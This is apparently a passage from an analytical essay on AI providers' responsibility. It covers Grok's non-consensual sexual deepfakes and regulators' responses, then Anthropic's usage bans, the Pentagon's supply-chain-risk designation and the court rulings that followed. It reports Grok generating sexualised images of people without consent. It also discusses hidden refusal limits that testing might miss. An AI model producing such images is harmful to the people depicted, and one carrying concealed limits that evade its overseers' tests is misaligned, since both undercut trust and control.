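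X first blamed the users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes part of a statement in which X warned that anyone who had Grok make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The users deserve blame, but the company may too. Undressing people in photographs was an obvious use for an image editor that would do it on request. xAI also ran the model, so it could have blocked the requests, and the pictures appeared publicly on X. Grok's safety team reportedly had only two or three members for most of 2025, although the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

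Governments reacted quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, India sent X a formal notice, and French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. The European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026, as The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reported.

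The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on January 12. Three days later, X said it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. But Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in October, with no finding against X. Ofcom is examining whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content, took proportionate measures to keep users from encountering it, and removed it quickly. It dropped its inquiry into X's duties to children for now, after X closed gaps in its age checks. A breach could cost X £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

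These duties concern what people encounter on X. British law treats an AI image that a user posts like any other post, but gaps in how the law covers chatbots meant Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, restricted such images in the app after Ofcom approached it.

The European Commission had not reached a decision in its DSA investigation by early December either. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, whether or not they know of a particular illegal post. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X's service or closely enough related to it. If the Commission disagrees, a platform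 could keep a risky product out of its reports by treating it as a separate service.

The EU's new ban on such systems came too late to cover the images of early 2026, but it would suit a similar case well. Users got the images through ordinary requests, without modifying anything, so the dispute would be about whether xAI's safeguards were adequate. The ban would not apply directly to people who made the images for private purposes, because the Act doesn't count them as deployers. They can still be punished under national criminal law, but that would not give xAI a defence.

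The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, and that victims can also go to court themselves. The European Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until January 8, 2027. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the Digital Services Act against X.

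## When the customer is a government: Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government is an unusual customer because it can use the law against a provider whose rules it dislikes. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system would identify a target, decide to attack it and launch the weapon on its own. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop both rules, though nobody has shown that it had broken either. When Anthropic would not drop them, the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security and began removing Claude from its systems.

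### A separate policy for the military

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security work, which it obtained through the company's partners. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes a separate, less restrictive usage policy for this work. The military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect certain kinds of intelligence. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) also lists weapons development as a permitted use.

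Governments need such exceptions because rules written for the public would block some of their legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix this. An exception in the contract has little effect if the model's training or filters still block the request.

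Anthropic's policy for military use always kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and for a long time the Pentagon did not treat these bans as a danger. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

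The Pentagon began insisting in September 2025 that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, according to Anthropic's later court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent the winter exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

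Amodei defended the ban on letting Claude kill without human control by arguing that it was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He defended the surveillance ban on the grounds that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong one.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to the whole industry by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Under such a clause, the law is the only limit on use, and the customer's lawyers interpret it first.

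The same month, American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in Caracas. According to media reports that Anthropic later filed in court, the two sides fell out over this operation. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the operation while talking to a company that supplies software to the Pentagon. It's unclear whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job, or that the job was legal or moral.

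Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, and the company did nothing to stop the use. Michael himself wrote that the existing terms "clearly permitted" it. The incident is poor evidence that the two bans got in the military's way. But officials had some reason to worry when they heard a supplier was asking about an operation, since they couldn't know what it would do if it disliked the answers.

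### The refusal and the designation

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. If Anthropic refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the Pentagon would be claiming that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

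Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close". The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all Pentagon systems within 180 days.

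More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and the company estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government's lawyers later described a narrower ban than Hegseth had announced. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the California court that military contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

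### What Anthropic could see, change or switch off

The main justification for the designation was a March 2 memo in which Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Two weeks later he told the California court that this was reasonably likely. Anthropic replied with sworn statements about how it delivers Claude to the military, and the government offered no evidence against them.

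| Power | What Anthropic can do once Claude is on a military network | The government's later position |
|---|---|---|
| See | It can't read prompts. A monitoring tool scores their risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores. | No evidence to the contrary |
| Change | It can't alter the model in use. It can only train a new one to replace it. | Anthropic might hide limits in the new one |
| Switch off | It can't. | Dropped the claim that it could |

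By March 24, Michael had stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign* quotes Anthropic's complaint that the designation was now "in search of a justification". The government said its "true concern" was that Anthropic might secretly build limits into a future model before delivering it.

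The remaining disagreement is about testing. The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new model with prompts that imitate real tasks, and they decide whether to install it. Anthropic thinks this is enough protection, while the government argues that tests might miss a hidden limit.

The government's concern about rare failures is reasonable, because tests can miss them. Suppose a new model wrongly refuses one military request in 10,000. A test with 5,000 random requests would miss the fault about 61% of the time (0.9999^5,000), while one with 50,000 would miss it less than 1% of the time. But even the larger test could miss a limit that applies only in a situation nobody thought to include. It could also miss faults that a developer introduces by accident, so testers can't rule out such faults in any company's model.

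### Two laws on supply-chain risk

Congress wrote the laws on supply-chain risk to guard against hidden sabotage, such as malicious code in a component that the military buys. Hegseth used two of these laws against Anthropic, and the company had to challenge each action in a different court.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence law for the 2011 budget year | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
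| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it | The same, but also extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| What officials must find | That exclusion is necessary and no milder measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Who must receive notice | Committees of Congress | The supplier, which may respond; in urgent cases this can wait |
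| Anthropic's challenge | Succeeded in California on August 27 | Failed in Washington on September 25 |

### The ruling in California

Judge Rita Lin ruled that the section 3252 designation was unlawful. She reasoned that an adversary who might subvert a system acts covertly, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly and argued for them in emails. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. The difference was that officials said they no longer trusted Anthropic, and Lin found that this was mainly because the company had criticised them in public.

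Lin therefore also ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which violates the First Amendment. In his memo, Michael had complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin didn't believe this, because Anthropic's two bans had been in force all along and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the argument became public.

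The procedure was faulty too. Officials acted without giving Anthropic a chance to respond, although the company could have corrected their mistake about switching Claude off. Michael wrote the risk assessment while negotiating the contract, although Pentagon regulations assign the assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors from all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

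Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She did not order the Pentagon to use Claude, and the Pentagon could still end its contracts and choose another supplier by lawful means.

### The appeals ruling and the dissent

In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued. The court weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one (No. 26-1049).

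Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word implies bad intent because it appears in a list with sabotage and malicious functions. The majority read it as "arrange, operate, or control", so that a company manipulates its product by training it to refuse certain tasks. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but those intentions were irrelevant under the majority's reading.

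Katsas also responded to the argument that Anthropic can't alter a model after delivery. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes him as writing that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude would fail to act when needed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court relied partly on earlier refusals, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

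The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, because the definition in section 4713 does not include the word "adversary". The two courts disagree more directly about the Pentagon's motive. Lin concluded that officials were punishing Anthropic for what it had said, while the majority found that they excluded it for refusing a contract term.

The majority's explanation is harder to accept because the government told Lin's court that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. If so, signing the contract would not have removed the risk. The government could answer that the refusal made it aware of the risk, but this doesn't explain why it was still close to signing a contract the day after the designation.

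Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. She argued that Congress meant the 2018 law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that any contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

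On October 13, Anthropic asked the court's full bench to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign suppliers into one that could reach every government contractor. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words supported a different reading. The government replied on November 18 that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

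In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court apparently had not decided by early December, so the designation was still in force. It keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work for the Pentagon, but not out of the rest of the federal government.

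### Who should decide on lawful uses of force?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026) quotes a similar statement by Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

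1. In a democracy, elected leaders and the officials who answer to them decide how to use force, within the law.
2. A vendor that forbids a lawful military use makes part of that decision itself.
3. Voters did not choose the vendor and can't remove it.
4. The military should therefore insist on terms that allow every lawful use.

Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", as Amodei wrote in February. He also wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

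The main dispute is over the second premise. A company that refuses to sell something for a certain purpose decides what it will take part in, but the government can still buy from someone else. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If he was right, Anthropic had no veto, and its refusal probably prevented neither use. The government's premise would be much stronger if only one company made a model good enough for the task.

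The Pentagon's case would also be stronger if the military had to ask permission during an operation. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but it would make the outcome of an attack depend on an executive's decision that day, whereas a commander can plan around a fixed ban. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operations beyond its usage policy.

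Another reply is that a use can be lawful simply because nobody foresaw it when the law was written. Suppose a government agency can legally buy mobile phone location records. An analyst who can trace 20 phones a day would need about 200 years to trace the million phones in a large city. A model could perhaps do it in a day and identify everyone who had visited a mosque or a protest. Every step would be legal, although the legislators who allowed such purchases probably never imagined this result.

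The government can answer that Congress should then change the law, and that a company's executives have no mandate to do so. This is a good argument against letting Anthropic set limits for the whole country, but a weaker one for making Anthropic supply the tool while Congress considers the matter.

The conclusion supports writing an "any lawful use" clause into contracts and turning away companies that won't sign. The Pentagon went further, and the conclusion doesn't show that a company that declines should lose its other customers. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) supports the designation but accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. According to Notice & Comment, the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels, but it chose a rarely used law.

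### Is a capability unreliable if its maker can alter it?

The government's other argument does not depend on who has the right to decide. Thayer, who filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, writes of the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. The majority's reading of section 4713 rests on a similar idea:

1. Lives may depend on a military system working as expected.
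2. A supplier that can alter the system can make it fail.
3. A failure does the same damage whether the supplier's motives are good or bad.
4. The military may therefore exclude such a supplier without proving bad intent.

The argument is right that the control providers try to keep has a real drawback. The Swiss cantons' right to recall their regiments protected the cantons, but a king might lose his infantry in the middle of a war. When Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's services, it showed that a provider can also withdraw support from a modern military, which would concern any army whether or not Microsoft was right.

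The strength of the argument against Anthropic depends on the second premise. Anthropic could not alter or stop a model already on the Pentagon's networks. If it decided the military had gone too far, it could refuse to deliver the next version, but the current one would keep working. A customer refused a sale still has an ageing system to use while it looks for another supplier, whereas disabling a system in use could leave soldiers without help during an attack.

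Anthropic could still train limits into a new model, and it openly does so. Defenders of the designation can argue that this distinguishes it from other suppliers, whose ability to tamper with their products is only theoretical. But when a company announces its limits, the customer can test for them, plan around them or buy something else. Undisclosed limits, which could be in any company's model, are a greater risk to the Pentagon.

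Lin objected that the argument covers too many companies, since many suppliers of military software could slip something unwanted into an update. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) also warns that the majority's interpretation may reach other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs. The majority can reply that the Pentagon doesn't have to designate every supplier it could. That leaves the secretary with wide discretion, and suppliers can't easily predict how he will use it.

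The third premise is true of the damage a failure does, but motive still affects how likely a failure is. A saboteur looks for the moment when a failure will hurt most, while a company that wants to keep its customer has good reason to avoid failures and repair them quickly, as Anthropic did for the CDC. Officials who ignore motive give up one of the better ways to judge a risk they can't measure directly.

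A sensible military would want suppliers to disclose every limit, and would test new versions before installing them and keep an old version and a second supplier in reserve. These precautions would have dealt with most of the risk Anthropic posed. Lin found no evidence in the record that the Pentagon had considered milder measures before the section 3252 designation.

### The terms that rival companies accepted

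OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted the use of its models for "all lawful purposes", but said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using the models to direct autonomous weapons. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted all lawful uses a few days earlier. In April, Google reportedly agreed to any lawful government purpose.

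| Company | Permitted uses | Stated limits | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until March 2026 | Those in its military policy | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | The contract, and whatever limits it trains into a model before delivery |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No domestic mass surveillance; no directing of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | Its own safety filters, delivery only through the cloud, and staff with security clearances |
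| Google, as reported | Any lawful government purpose | Not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | The contract, which gives Google no veto over lawful operations |
| xAI, as reported | All lawful uses | None announced | None announced |

The companies' stated limits differ in who defines them, although they sound alike. OpenAI's limit on weapons applies only where law or policy requires human control, whereas Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare did not depend on the Pentagon's rules about such control. OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was agreed, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit by relaxing its rules later. Google's wording does not specify how much oversight is appropriate, and Google reportedly has to adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

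OpenAI says its safeguards make up for the broader permission. A company that delivers a model through the cloud and runs its own filters can block a forbidden request, which Anthropic could not do once Claude was on a military network. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, but outsiders can't check how well the filters work on classified requests.

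If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon allowed OpenAI more of the control that it called dangerous for Anthropic to have. A filter that OpenAI runs could stop a request during an operation. Under the majority's reading of section 4713, building such a filter presumably also counts as manipulating the product. The Pentagon may trust OpenAI more, or it may make the final decision on what the filters block.

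OpenAI's staff with security clearances might notice if the military used a model to track Americans on a large scale. The Pentagon's lawyers could reply that the work was lawful and perhaps cite a legal opinion that the public can't read. OpenAI would then have to accept their interpretation or withdraw the service, knowing what had happened to Anthropic.
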